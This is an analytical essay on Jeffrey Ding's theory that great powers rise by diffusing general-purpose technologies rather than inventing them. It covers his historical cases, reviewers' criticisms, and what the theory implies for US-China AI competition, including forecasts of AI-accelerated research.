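# Jeffrey Ding's diffusion thesis and what it implies for AI chip export controls

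## What is diffusion capacity, and how does it make a country powerful?

Diffusion capacity is a country's ability to spread and adopt innovations across its economy, wherever they first appeared. It is the central idea of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a book by the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding about how technological revolutions move economic leadership from one country to another. Ding argues that leadership goes to the country that uses breakthroughs most widely, rather than to the one that makes them, as the usual account holds. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, the book combines case studies of three industrial revolutions with statistical analysis, and its findings bear on how AI could affect the balance of power between the United States and China. Ding first set out the theory at length in his Oxford doctoral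 thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021).

Ding is concerned with economic power, and wants to explain why one great power sustains faster growth than its rivals over decades and overtakes them as the leading economy. He measures this by productivity, roughly how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and other inputs, because productivity growth drives most long-run economic growth. A great power needs size as well as productivity. Switzerland has a higher income per head than the United States but is too small to count, while China during the first industrial revolution had the world's largest output but spent its surplus supporting a large and poor population.

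### Invention, innovation and diffusion

In an interview with The Wire China, Ding split technological change into three phases. Invention is the first breakthrough, innovation is its first practical application, and diffusion is the spread of that application among users. The dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current, went through all three. Michael Faraday demonstrated the principle in 1831, and manufacturers began selling industrial dynamos in the 1870s. The large rise in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, after electricity had spread through factories.

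Ding uses "diffusion" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean the spread of a technology within a country's economy, not between countries. The technology must also be used successfully, so a firm that buys a machine and runs it badly adds little to diffusion.

Electricity also shows how countries can innovate at about the same time but adopt the technology at very different rates. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884, and their first electric trams between 1887 and 1896. Yet by 1900 the United States had ten times the tram mileage of Germany, its nearest competitor, and by 1913 more than twice the capacity for generating alternating current. These figures are totals, so part of the lead reflects the United States being the largest of the four countries, but size can hardly explain a tenfold difference in tram mileage.

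### General-purpose technologies and their long delay

The theory concerns only general-purpose technologies, which have three features: they keep improving, they have uses across the economy, and they depend on complementary innovations, meaning that other technologies must change before the full benefit arrives. (Ding shortens the term to GPT, which is unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name.) The uses must also differ from one another. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, whereas electricity lights rooms, drives machines and runs appliances.

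The third feature explains most of the delay. In a steam-age factory, a single engine turned shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The real gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and so let engineers redesign the whole plant. This required new layouts and retrained workers, and it had to wait for the steam turbine, which made it practical to generate power centrally and sell it as a utility. Each of these changes took years, and factory after factory had to go through them. If adaptation takes half a century, a head start of two or three years gains a country little.

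*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. In it, Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics at Tufts University, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because telling policymakers to favour general-purpose technologies is of little use unless analysts can identify them beforehand. Ding concedes that nobody can forecast them perfectly but points to early signals. For instance, the economist Sergio Petralia takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical classes they fall into. Ding told The Wire China that AI is a stronger candidate than biotechnology or blockchain, based on both patent citations and job advertisements. Such measures capture breadth of use, but they are weaker evidence about productivity, which the theory sets out to explain.

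### The rival view: leading sectors

Ding argues mainly against leading-sector theory, the view that power goes to the country that dominates innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The economic historian Walt Rostow drew up the classic sequence of such industries, from cotton textiles through railways, steel and chemicals to cars, and scholars of international relations later adapted it.

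Leading-sector theory treats a whole country as if it were a firm with a new product. The firm sells its invention at home until the market fills up, and then exports it. It earns monopoly profits until foreign firms learn to make the product too. Ding gives the example of a country that comes up with a new iPhone and has a brief window to sell it around the world and reinvest the profits before others bring out their own.

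The two theories differ on three points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Mostly early, while the new industry is growing fastest | Mostly late, after a long period of adaptation |
| Which phase gives the advantage | Innovation: one country monopolises the new industry | Diffusion: one country spreads the technology more widely than its rivals |
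| How widely growth is spread | Concentrated in a few industries | Dispersed across many industries |

Ding borrows an image from the political economists Abraham Newman and John Zysman to explain when a new technology brings the most benefit. On the leading-sector view, a new technology is like money scattered on the ground. People pick up the large notes first, so only small change remains. Ding compares a general-purpose technology to seed, which yields little until it has had a long time to grow.

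The two theories agree on the importance of some technologies, such as electricity. They differ on cars, which created a huge new industry without becoming a general-purpose technology. They also differ on machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. A leading-sector theorist would pass over these because in the mid-nineteenth century they were neither a new industry nor close to the largest, but Ding includes them.

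Ding argues that firms in advanced economies soon imitate or license one another's innovations, and cites econometric work in which imitation explains more of the divergence in growth rates among these economies than innovation does. If so, a monopoly on a new industry loses its value over time, and lasting differences come from how each country uses the knowledge they all share. The argument would be weaker for any technology that a leader could keep from others for decades.

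### Skill infrastructure

Ding argues that skill infrastructure explains why some countries spread a general-purpose technology faster than others at a similar level of development. Skill infrastructure consists of the education and training systems that widen the pool of engineers able to apply the technology. Other institutions, such as industry standards bodies, also help a technology spread, and Ding treats the condition of skill infrastructure as an indicator of how well those institutions work.

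The potential adopters of a general-purpose technology include nearly all economic sectors, Ding said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024). A hospital and a machine shop have different equipment and routines, so somebody in each has to fit the technology to the work, keep it running and adapt it as it improves. Little of this work requires brilliance, but there is so much of it that the supply of competent people determines how fast the technology spreads.

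Ding's example for AI is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who became an expert in managing automation at a warehouse of 4PX, a logistics firm that Alibaba controls. Ding remarks that Yuan will not found a new school of AI research, but that people with his skills are the ones to count when judging whether a country can spread AI.

To produce such people in large numbers, a country has to turn scattered know-how into something ordinary colleges can teach, as new engineering disciplines have done in the past. Ding advises paying more attention to how many chemical engineers a country has than to how good its chemists are. Germany had the stronger chemists before the First World War, but the United States was first to make chemical engineering a discipline and, according to Ding, eventually gained the most from chemistry.

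When firms across a national market follow the same technical standards, engineers can reuse more of their work, because a solution that works in one firm will probably fit the next. Standards bodies also pass information between the makers of a technology and the industries that apply it. Links between universities and companies do something similar for research. Applying a new method takes both academics' knowledge of what it can do and firms' knowledge of which problems are worth the expense of solving.

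Elite laboratories contribute little to diffusion capacity. They produce new ideas and a small number of exceptional graduates, most of whom will never work in a warehouse or a parts supplier. They also do not write the standards for industries they have no dealings with. Foreign and domestic firms alike can use their published results, so a country can host the best laboratory in the world while other countries make better use of its discoveries. Ding describes competition between great powers as a contest to build the closest connections between a country's "Silicon Valleys and Detroits or Iowa Citys".

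The theory is least settled on what makes skill infrastructure effective. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, ask which arrangements work, and want an answer that does not simply infer them from a country's success. Ding admits that the book does not specify them. The form of skill infrastructure has changed from one period to the next, from evening lectures for mechanics to degrees in computer science, but its function has always been to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. Defining it by that function risks circularity, since any country that spread a technology widely would count as having had the right institutions. Measuring skills separately, for example by counting the universities able to train engineers in a field, avoids this problem, though such counts are rough.

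Skills are also only one of several factors that affect how quickly a country adopts new technologies. Ding told The Wire China that richer countries adopt them faster because their firms have more to spend, and that weak competition slows adoption. He singles out skills partly because talent affects everything else, and partly because Japan was closer to the United States on some of the other factors but trained and attracted far fewer software engineers. Japan's case alone cannot show how much each factor matters.

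### When innovation and diffusion come apart

Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world. A country whose diffusion capacity lags well behind its innovation capacity has what Ding calls a diffusion deficit. The standard example is the Soviet Union in the 1960s. A country with a diffusion surplus is better at using advances than at originating them, as the United States was in the late nineteenth century. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) applied the idea to China and argued that forecasts of its rise rely too heavily on measures of innovation.

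A country's innovation capacity and diffusion capacity are often highly correlated, as Ding (2023) accepts in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, written testimony for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it. Outsiders also learn it slowly, because much of the knowledge that makes a technology work is learned on the job and hard to write down.

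A country's capacity to adopt new technology can differ from its capacity to invent it for several reasons. Openness to trade brings in foreign technology, and some countries have institutions that reward firms for adopting it. A broad base of skills helps whether or not the country does much original research. Latecomers sometimes move faster than pioneers because they have less old equipment to replace; mobile payments, for instance, can spread quickly where few people have credit cards. The testimony cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in the high-income OECD countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Most of those countries are small, and the share is presumably lower for an economy as large as the United States. Even so, the estimate suggests that a country can grow rich largely from discoveries made abroad if it can absorb them.

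Innovation measures can therefore mislead forecasters. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cites a study that compared several indicators with later changes in productivity. Research spending and patenting rates, the two standard measures of innovation capacity, tracked those changes less closely than measures of how widely information about new products and processes was circulating.

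### What the theory leaves out

In testimony to the commission in February 2023, Ding said that the argument applies to a rising power's ability to exploit new technology and grow faster than its rivals over the long run. It has less bearing on military power, control over global supply chains or national prestige, where Ding allows that analysts may be right to put innovation first. Ding (2023) repeated the caveat for AI in testimony to the Senate that September. On a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding added that the book is about how technology drove Britain's rise, assuming that it did, and is not a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

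The boundary is blurred. An army can be the first to field a new weapon and still be slow to equip its units with it, so Ding thinks diffusion deserves some attention in military affairs too. The thesis also treats productive capacity as the foundation of military strength, which would make diffusion decisive for armies in the long run. But that effect takes decades, and the theory was not built to tell a government what a rival's forces could do with a new technology in the next few years.

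A government that wants to hold back a rival can use supply-side controls, such as an export ban on advanced chips, to deny the rival the inputs for a technology. It can also use demand-side measures, which change how much the rival wants or needs the technology without restricting its access to the inputs.

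## Does history support the theory?

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. Britain became the leading economy during the first, and the United States overtook Britain during the second. Many observers expected Japan to overtake the United States during the third, but it never did. The two theories differ on which technologies were the source of economic leadership in each period.

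| Period | Leading-sector theory emphasises | Ding emphasises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery and mechanisation | Britain overtook France and the Netherlands |
| United States, 1870–1914 | Chemicals, electrical goods, steel | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
| Japan, about 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics, semiconductors | Computers in every industry | The United States kept its lead |

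In the doctoral thesis behind the book, Ding tests each case on the three points on which the theories differ: when the gains came, whether innovation or diffusion gave the advantage, and how widely growth was spread. He then checks whether the winner's training system suited the pattern he finds. To decide who led, he compares several measures of productivity, since any single one can mislead. In the early 1800s, for instance, American manufacturing workers already produced more per head than British ones, although Britain was clearly ahead on every other measure.

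Ding chose the cases to favour the rival leading-sector theory. Scholars usually treat the British and American rises as the classic examples of leadership won through new industries, and many read Japan's rise the same way. If the theory fails in these cases, that is stronger evidence against it than failure in cases its supporters would never have picked.

### The United States, 1870–1914

The United States took over from Britain as the most productive large economy, although a comparison of countries' newest industries in 1913 might have favored Germany. German firms made over 85 percent of the world's dyestuffs, then the most scientific branch of the chemical industry.

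Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacture, which meant making parts uniform enough to fit any copy of the product. Before that, a skilled worker had to file each part of a gun or a lock until it fitted the others. Uniform parts required machine tools that could repeat the same cut thousands of times. American armouries developed the method for muskets in the first half of the nineteenth century, and manufacturers later used it for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The method spread so far because all these products required the same few operations, such as turning, drilling and milling metal, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to another.

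The timing of the case fits the theory. By 1900, interchangeable manufacture had been developing for decades. Electricity and chemicals, the period's most famous general-purpose technologies, were still at an early stage of diffusion, according to Ding's thesis. The case also fits the theory's distinction between inventing a technology and using it. British engineers had pioneered many of the basic machine tools, but by 1907 machine intensity (roughly, the amount of machinery per worker) in American industry was more than twice the level in Britain or Germany.

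As evidence that growth was broad, Ding cites an estimate that the "great inventions" of the age, including electricity and the internal combustion engine, accounted for only 29 percent of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. This counts against any account that credits America's rise to a few new industries. It does not show that machine tools produced the other 71 percent, which could also reflect better transport, larger firms or many small improvements unrelated to metalworking.

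The main evidence on skills is the growth of engineering education. The United States had six engineering schools in 1862, when Congress began granting land to fund colleges that taught "the mechanic arts", and 126 in 1917. Ding argues that the shortage was of average mechanical engineers, and that American colleges were better at supplying them than the British system, which relied heavily on apprenticeship. But a count of American schools cannot show that the United States led Germany, which also had strong technical universities.

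Ding also considers two explanations from political science. One is that foreign threats push governments to support new technology, but the United States had weaker neighbours than Germany did. The other, the "varieties of capitalism" approach, attributes a country's technological strengths to how far its firms coordinate through markets or through long-term relationships. This approach usually places Britain and the United States in the same market-led group, so it does not easily explain why the United States overtook Britain.

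Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. American labour was scarce and expensive, which gave manufacturers a reason to buy machines regardless of the state of engineering education. The United States was also the world's largest steel producer by 1900, so a leading-sector theorist can reply that it did dominate a major new industry. Germany's strength in chemicals counts against the idea that leading in any new industry is enough, but steel could still help explain America's rise.

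### Britain, about 1780–1840

Ding disputes the usual account of the first industrial revolution, which gives cotton the leading role. Cotton output soared after the spinning jenny and the water frame mechanised spinning in the 1760s. But textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity, industrial production and income per head, according to Wellisz's summary of Ding's argument in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Another review, the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), stresses that productivity and industrial output began their steep rise only decades after the famous inventions.

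The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a leading sector that behaved exactly as its theorists expect would take a long time to show up in national figures. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth. To distinguish between the theories, Ding needs to show that growth was broad, and economic historians have long disagreed about that. Some find rapid productivity growth in cotton and a few other modernising industries, with little change elsewhere. Others find improvement across much of manufacturing, as Ding's account requires.

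Ding instead attributes Britain's rise to the spread of iron machinery. Cheaper and better iron let engineers replace wooden parts with metal ones, which kept their shape under load and could run faster. The same material and mechanical knowledge served mills, mines, workshops and transport. Ding gives a smaller role to the steam engine, often the first example people give of a general-purpose technology, because he argues that it spread too slowly to explain Britain's rise. He makes the same argument about electricity and America's rise.

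Most of the people who built and adapted the machines were mechanics with practical training. France had more prestigious engineering schools, including the École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, but they trained a small elite, largely for state service. In a review roundtable with colleagues, Drezner describes Ding's argument that British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

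### Japan, about 1960–2000

In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would become the world's leading economy. Its firms led in consumer electronics and in important parts of the semiconductor industry. Ding said in a 2024 EIG podcast interview, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, that Japan had narrowed its productivity gap with the United States to about 5 percent. Japan's productivity growth then fell from 2.4 percent a year in 1983–91 to 0.2 percent in the 1990s.

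Japan did not keep rising despite its dominance in new industries, contrary to the theory that such dominance brings economic leadership. Ding's explanation is that Japanese firms were very good at making electronics, but the rest of the economy was slow to use computers. Japan had strong exporters but weak service industries, and services make up most of a rich economy. American firms adopted computers more widely, helped by a much larger supply of software engineers, and the gap in computer use widened during the 1990s.

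Reviewers have found the Japanese case especially convincing. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it particularly effective because the leading country did not change, and Wei and Solingen, in Drezner and colleagues, see strong support for diffusion over leading sectors. Ding was more careful in a footnote to the thesis, where he accepts that the case is less relevant to his own theory because a country might fail to take the lead for countless reasons. Japan therefore provides good evidence against leading-sector theory but much weaker evidence for diffusion theory.

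Some of those other reasons are well known. Japan's share and property bubble burst at the start of the 1990s and left its banks with bad loans. Measured productivity tends to fall in a slump because firms keep workers and equipment they are not fully using. The timing also fits Ding's account poorly, since Japan's slowdown began several years before computers produced their large gains in American productivity in the second half of the 1990s. Slow computerisation may explain why Japan failed to share in those gains, but it is a less plausible explanation for the initial slowdown.

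David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, raises two further objections in the roundtable. The first is that Japan had far too few people to match the United States, and would have needed about three times the American income per head to do so. Ding replies that Japan's population was about half that of the United States, not a third as Kang says, and that the relevant measure combines economic size with efficiency. In the early 1990s Japan's income per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent, which made it a serious challenger. These figures are evidence against the claim that Japan was never in contention, though Japan would still have needed an income per head well above America's to match American total output.

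Kang's second objection is that Japan stagnated because its politicians would not carry out economic reforms and its society had become comfortable. He estimates that normal growth of 3 percent a year from 1990 would have made the economy almost five trillion dollars larger by 2019. Ding's reply on Japan addresses population but not this objection. The two explanations may overlap, since protected and uncompetitive service firms would also have had little reason to invest in computers.

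### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is Ding's main example of a diffusion deficit. It launched the first satellite in 1957 and trained many scientists, and some Western forecasters expected its economy to catch up with America's. By the 1970s and 1980s its productivity was falling. New methods spread slowly through Soviet industry, partly because managers were rewarded for meeting output targets and so had little reason to stop production to install better equipment.

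The Soviet case is a good warning against judging a country by its research, but it is little help in deciding which of the two theories is right. Ding left it out of the thesis's main comparison because the Soviet Union was not ahead in any of the period's candidate leading sectors or general-purpose technologies. Both theories therefore predict that it would fail. Central planning and heavy military spending could also have held back productivity, regardless of diffusion.

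### Did Ding choose the technologies with hindsight?

A historian who knows which country won can usually find a technology that it used well. The risk of choosing a technology to fit the outcome is considerable here, because scholars disagree about what counts as a general-purpose technology. Ding cites a review of eleven studies that together named 26 such technologies. Only steam, electricity and information technology were on all eleven lists. Leading-sector theory has the same problem. Ding found fifteen proposed sectors in five major studies, and only cotton textiles and chemicals were on every list.

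To identify general-purpose technologies, Ding starts with those that most studies accept and settles disputes by applying the definition. Cars do not qualify because they lack a variety of uses. Railways changed what almost every industry could buy and sell, but they do not qualify either because they only carry things. Interchangeable parts qualify because makers of very different products adopted the method. Ding also uses patent data, and he confirms leading sectors with industry growth rates. When a technology such as electricity qualifies under both theories, he treats it as a candidate for both and uses the historical evidence to determine which pattern it followed.

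These rules make the selection less arbitrary, but they do not remove the difficulty. Ding sets aside steam and electricity, two of the three technologies that everyone accepts, because they spread too late to explain the change of leader. His explanation therefore depends on a technology outside the consensus in two of the three cases. His choice of technology for the British case has also shifted. His thesis centres on iron, while reviews of his book describe its argument as being about mechanisation and the factory system. The two are closely related, but the change shows how much freedom an analyst has in deciding what counts as part of a technology.

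The theory could still have failed. If British factories had used as much machinery as American ones in 1907, interchangeable manufacture would have been a poor explanation for the American rise. Such checks depend on how one measures diffusion, and Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks in the roundtable what counts as successful uptake and by whose standards. Machine intensity, for example, measures how much equipment firms had, and some may have used it badly.

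### How much can three cases show?

Two of Ding's three cases are countries that went through a technological revolution and became the leading economy. Choosing cases by their outcome is a well-known error in statistics, because it leaves out countries that had the supposed cause but not the result. Ding replies that he wants to trace how changes of economic leader happened, not estimate how much a given technological change raises a country's chance of taking the lead. Such changes of leader are so rare that a random sample of countries and periods would contain hardly any.

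This is a fair defence of the method, but it limits the conclusion. Close study of the American case can show whether machine tools spread widely and whether productivity rose in the industries that adopted them, but not how often a great power spreads a technology well and still falls behind. Wei and Solingen observe that not all top diffusers become dominant powers, and ask whether technology is necessary but not sufficient for dominance. The cases also do little to separate the effect of technology from the effects of everything else that differed between the countries. Ding accepts that he cannot control for other causes when selecting cases, and tries to weigh them within each one.

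A statistical chapter in the book tests the theory on more countries. According to Wei and Solingen, it examines software engineering skills and the spread of computers across a broad sample of countries. The chapter therefore tests one step in the argument, that skills lead to diffusion. The next step, that diffusion leads to economic leadership, still depends on the historical cases, because most countries in any large sample were never competing to be the leading economy.

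Ding limited the thesis's findings to great powers at the technological frontier, meaning countries already using the most advanced methods, so applying the theory to other countries also goes beyond the limits he set. What helps a country catch up may differ from what helps it pull ahead. Ding cites work by Drezner in which the institutions that helped developing countries catch up could hold back innovation once those countries reached the frontier. He also cites evidence that higher education and openness to trade do more for growth in countries closer to the frontier. A large country that is still catching up in much of its economy may therefore not follow the British or American pattern. The thesis also limits its findings to periods of technological revolution.

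### Are skills a cause of growth or a result?

Growth could also have led to more technical education, since a fast-growing economy can afford more colleges, and firms that have bought new machines will want engineers to run them. Some of the dates fit this explanation. Most of Britain's mechanics' institutes, which taught working men in the evenings, opened from the 1820s onwards, when mechanisation was well under way. The American count of 126 engineering schools is from 1917, after the United States had overtaken Britain.

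Japan is Ding's best evidence against the view that causation runs only from economic success to skills. It was rich, had grown quickly for decades and led the world in electronics, yet it did not produce software engineers on the American scale. The Japanese case doesn't show whether skills and diffusion fed each other in the countries that succeeded, or whether something else produced both.

Politics could be that something else. Drezner complains in the roundtable that the theory has no politics in it. In his account, countries in the theory either spread a technology or fail to, and the book has little on who wins, who loses and what governments must give up. Wei and Solingen want more attention to how governments or powerful interests block technologies that threaten them. Ding agrees that the origins of skill infrastructure need more study, and suggests that decentralised education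 and research systems may respond better when a new technology changes the demand for engineers. He adds that policies to spread a technology struggle to win support because their benefits are scattered across the economy, while support for a single industry has obvious winners.

If Ding is right about decentralised systems, skills grow partly in response to the technology's spread, so causation runs in both directions. This is compatible with the theory if some countries respond much faster than others and gain from doing so. The most useful evidence would be about timing within a country, such as whether regions or industries that trained more engineers early on adopted machine tools or computers sooner than similar ones that trained fewer.

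## Is AI a sprint or a marathon, and who is ahead in spreading it?

The industrial revolutions in Ding's book took decades to change which economy led the world. Many American officials expect AI to decide this within a few years, through a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this idea came to guide the Biden administration, with encouragement from technology executives, investors and foundations. Ding thinks the idea has led the United States to prepare for the wrong kind of race.

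### Ding's case against the race narrative

In 2023 Ding and two other AI policy researchers, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs*. They had examined 26 Chinese large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and concluded that China was years behind its competitors rather than months. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding said Chinese labs lagged because they relied on Western labs to open up new lines of research, had less high-quality Chinese text to train on, and worked under political limits on speech. He told senators not to believe that regulating American AI would let China race ahead.

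The estimate of "years" soon became outdated. Ding told EIG in December 2024 that Chinese labs had got around the shortage of text by training on English as well as Chinese. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, an essay from about the same time, he noted that some Chinese models had beaten their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. But the diffusion thesis does not depend on the 2023 estimate, which was about innovation capacity. If both countries can build good models, it matters more which one makes better use of them.

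Ding's RAND paper *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (30 September 2025) describes two views of the competition. In the first, countries are sprinting towards a clear finish line, the arrival of AGI, and the next few years will decide the winner. In the second, which Ding favours, they are running a "diffusion marathon" to spread AI through their economies. In a South China Morning Post interview excerpted in Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that believers in the sprint expect the winner to gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. He said the marathon lasts for decades and has no obvious finish line, and that a country does well in it by getting AI into small businesses in places like Qinghai or Iowa.

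Most of the RAND paper is about how the United States should carry out a national diffusion strategy. Ding had already suggested to Congress in 2023 that it increase support for community colleges that train AI workers, and for applied technology centres and advisory services that help small firms adopt new methods. He also proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, to provide more balanced comparisons with China. The Trump administration called slow adoption the main bottleneck in its AI action plan, but Ding told the newspaper that the administration had done far more to damage American diffusion than to help it.

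Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, adds a third camp to the sprinters and marathoners, which compares AI to the dot-com bubble and wants the government to avoid overbuilding. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races with China, including separate ones to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. On their view, a country could win one and lose another, so preparing only for Ding's marathon would also be risky.

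### Could AI shorten its own diffusion?

Ding's timetable depends on how users have to adapt, as factory owners did when they redesigned their plants for electricity. Unlike electricity, AI might do much of this work itself.

The argument has two steps. First, AI systems that are good at AI research help to build better systems, which do the research faster still. Through this feedback, called recursive self-improvement, a company with a lead of a few months could extend it. Second, the resulting systems could write the software that connects them to a firm's records, redesign its procedures and stand in for engineers it has been unable to hire. Firms would then have much less need to wait for colleges to train people. If both steps hold, a short lead in innovation could turn into a long lead in productivity, and the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to AI.

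Evidence for the first step has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at under 4 percent.

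They now expect that by some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would prefer automated researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's estimate for one company influenced these forecasts most, and it has a wide range. But several simpler extrapolations in the same update also point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

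OpenAI's figures on its own staff are less dramatic but point the same way. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex coding for inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

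Ding has answered the objection twice. In 2024 he accepted that people could reasonably think AI was different. But he told EIG that commercial use would be messier than the theory of self-improvement suggests, because firms would still need people to monitor the systems and reorganise work around them. He replied more fully in May 2026 in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, where he complained that he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away.

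He also described an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor output from the AI, and its main job became designing the environment the agents worked in. Ding argues that if three specialists at a leading lab had to reorganise their work this way, an entire economy or army will take a long time to do the same.

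This is a good argument about the second step but a weak one against the first. Missed forecasts are a reason for caution, but OpenAI reached its research-intern goal on the date it had set a year earlier. One reader of the newsletter, who admired the book, objected that Ding had dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement except in one sentence. Ding's historical evidence covers more than ten general-purpose technologies, but none could take over the work of improving itself or training its users.

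Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take rapid progress more seriously but still expect slow change. They regard advanced AI as transformative and include recursive self-improvement among the things that need study. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will. Their paper is the founding statement of a new research organisation, so this is a thesis for them to test, and they have offered little evidence for it so far. The early car industry shows why technical progress may not be enough for a technology to spread. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* describes how French and German engineers had the initial lead but found only a niche market, because there were few good roads and production costs were high.

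Fast research and slow adoption can therefore happen together. A hospital that can buy a far better model next year will still have to decide who is liable for its mistakes and get doctors to change how they work. Even if AI drafts the new procedures, the staff will still have to agree to them. Kapoor and colleagues and Ding probably have the stronger argument about economy-wide productivity for the next several years, although the lag may well be much shorter than electricity's.

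Ding's argument is weaker where a technology can matter with only a few users. A single agency could use a new model to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. Anthropic has claimed that armed forces could field some new AI capabilities within weeks. Ding replies in ChinAI that electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. It is reasonable to expect AI to change an army as a whole that slowly, but that doesn't rule out an early advantage in a narrow field such as cyber operations.

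An early lead would also have to last. Lifland and colleagues, who think automated researchers are close, warn that China could probably steal the method for training them and perhaps the models themselves. If it did, China would benefit from the feedback too, and the capacity to adopt AI would again help decide who gained most.

### How Ding measures China's diffusion deficit

Ding's best-known evidence for a Chinese diffusion deficit comes from the Global Innovation Index, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes each year. Ding sorted indicators from the 2020 edition into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and the diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each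 country's world rankings within each group.

China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, almost level with the American average of 11.9. Its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, about 20 places behind the American average of 26.9.

The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places compared with China's 33. The choice of indicators is one likely reason. A measure based on a country's three best universities or firms favours large countries, which have more to choose from, while size alone does not strengthen links between firms and universities. Some of China's apparent deficit may therefore reflect its size. But the United States is also large and has a smaller gap, which suggests that size does not explain all of China's.

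Averaging ranks also loses information. A country that comes 10th on four indicators and 110th on a fifth has an average rank of 30, the same as a country that comes 30th on all five, even though only the first has a severe weakness. Ranks don't show how far apart countries are, so 20 places could separate countries with very similar scores or very different ones. A simple average also gives every indicator the same weight, although some surely matter more for the spread of AI than others.

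Ding uses several other measures, and most of them are old.

| Measure | China | United States | Year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 | 2020 |
| Average rank, diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 | 2020 |
| Rank for access to and use of information technology | 83rd | 16th | 2017 |
| Cloud computing adoption by firms | Less than half the US rate | Over 85 percent | 2018 |
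| AI papers written jointly by universities and companies | Less than half the US number | Most in the world | 2015–19 |
| Universities with published AI researchers | 29 | 159 | 2020–21 |

All of these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. China rose from 14th overall in 2020 to 11th in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024), but the overall rank mixes innovation with diffusion, so the rise does not show whether the diffusion deficit has narrowed. WIPO also warns in *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) that missing data and changes to its method affect comparisons between years. Updating the result would require repeating Ding's sorting on a recent edition.

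The count of universities fits Ding's theory most closely, because it is meant to measure how many institutions can train average AI engineers. A university qualifies if it employs at least one researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference, which is a low bar. The United States leads China by more than five to one, which is striking given that it has about a quarter of China's population. But the count treats a small department and a huge one alike, and doesn't measure how many students either teaches. Conference research is also an odd way to judge the training of ordinary engineers, since Ding thinks elite research contributes little to diffusion.

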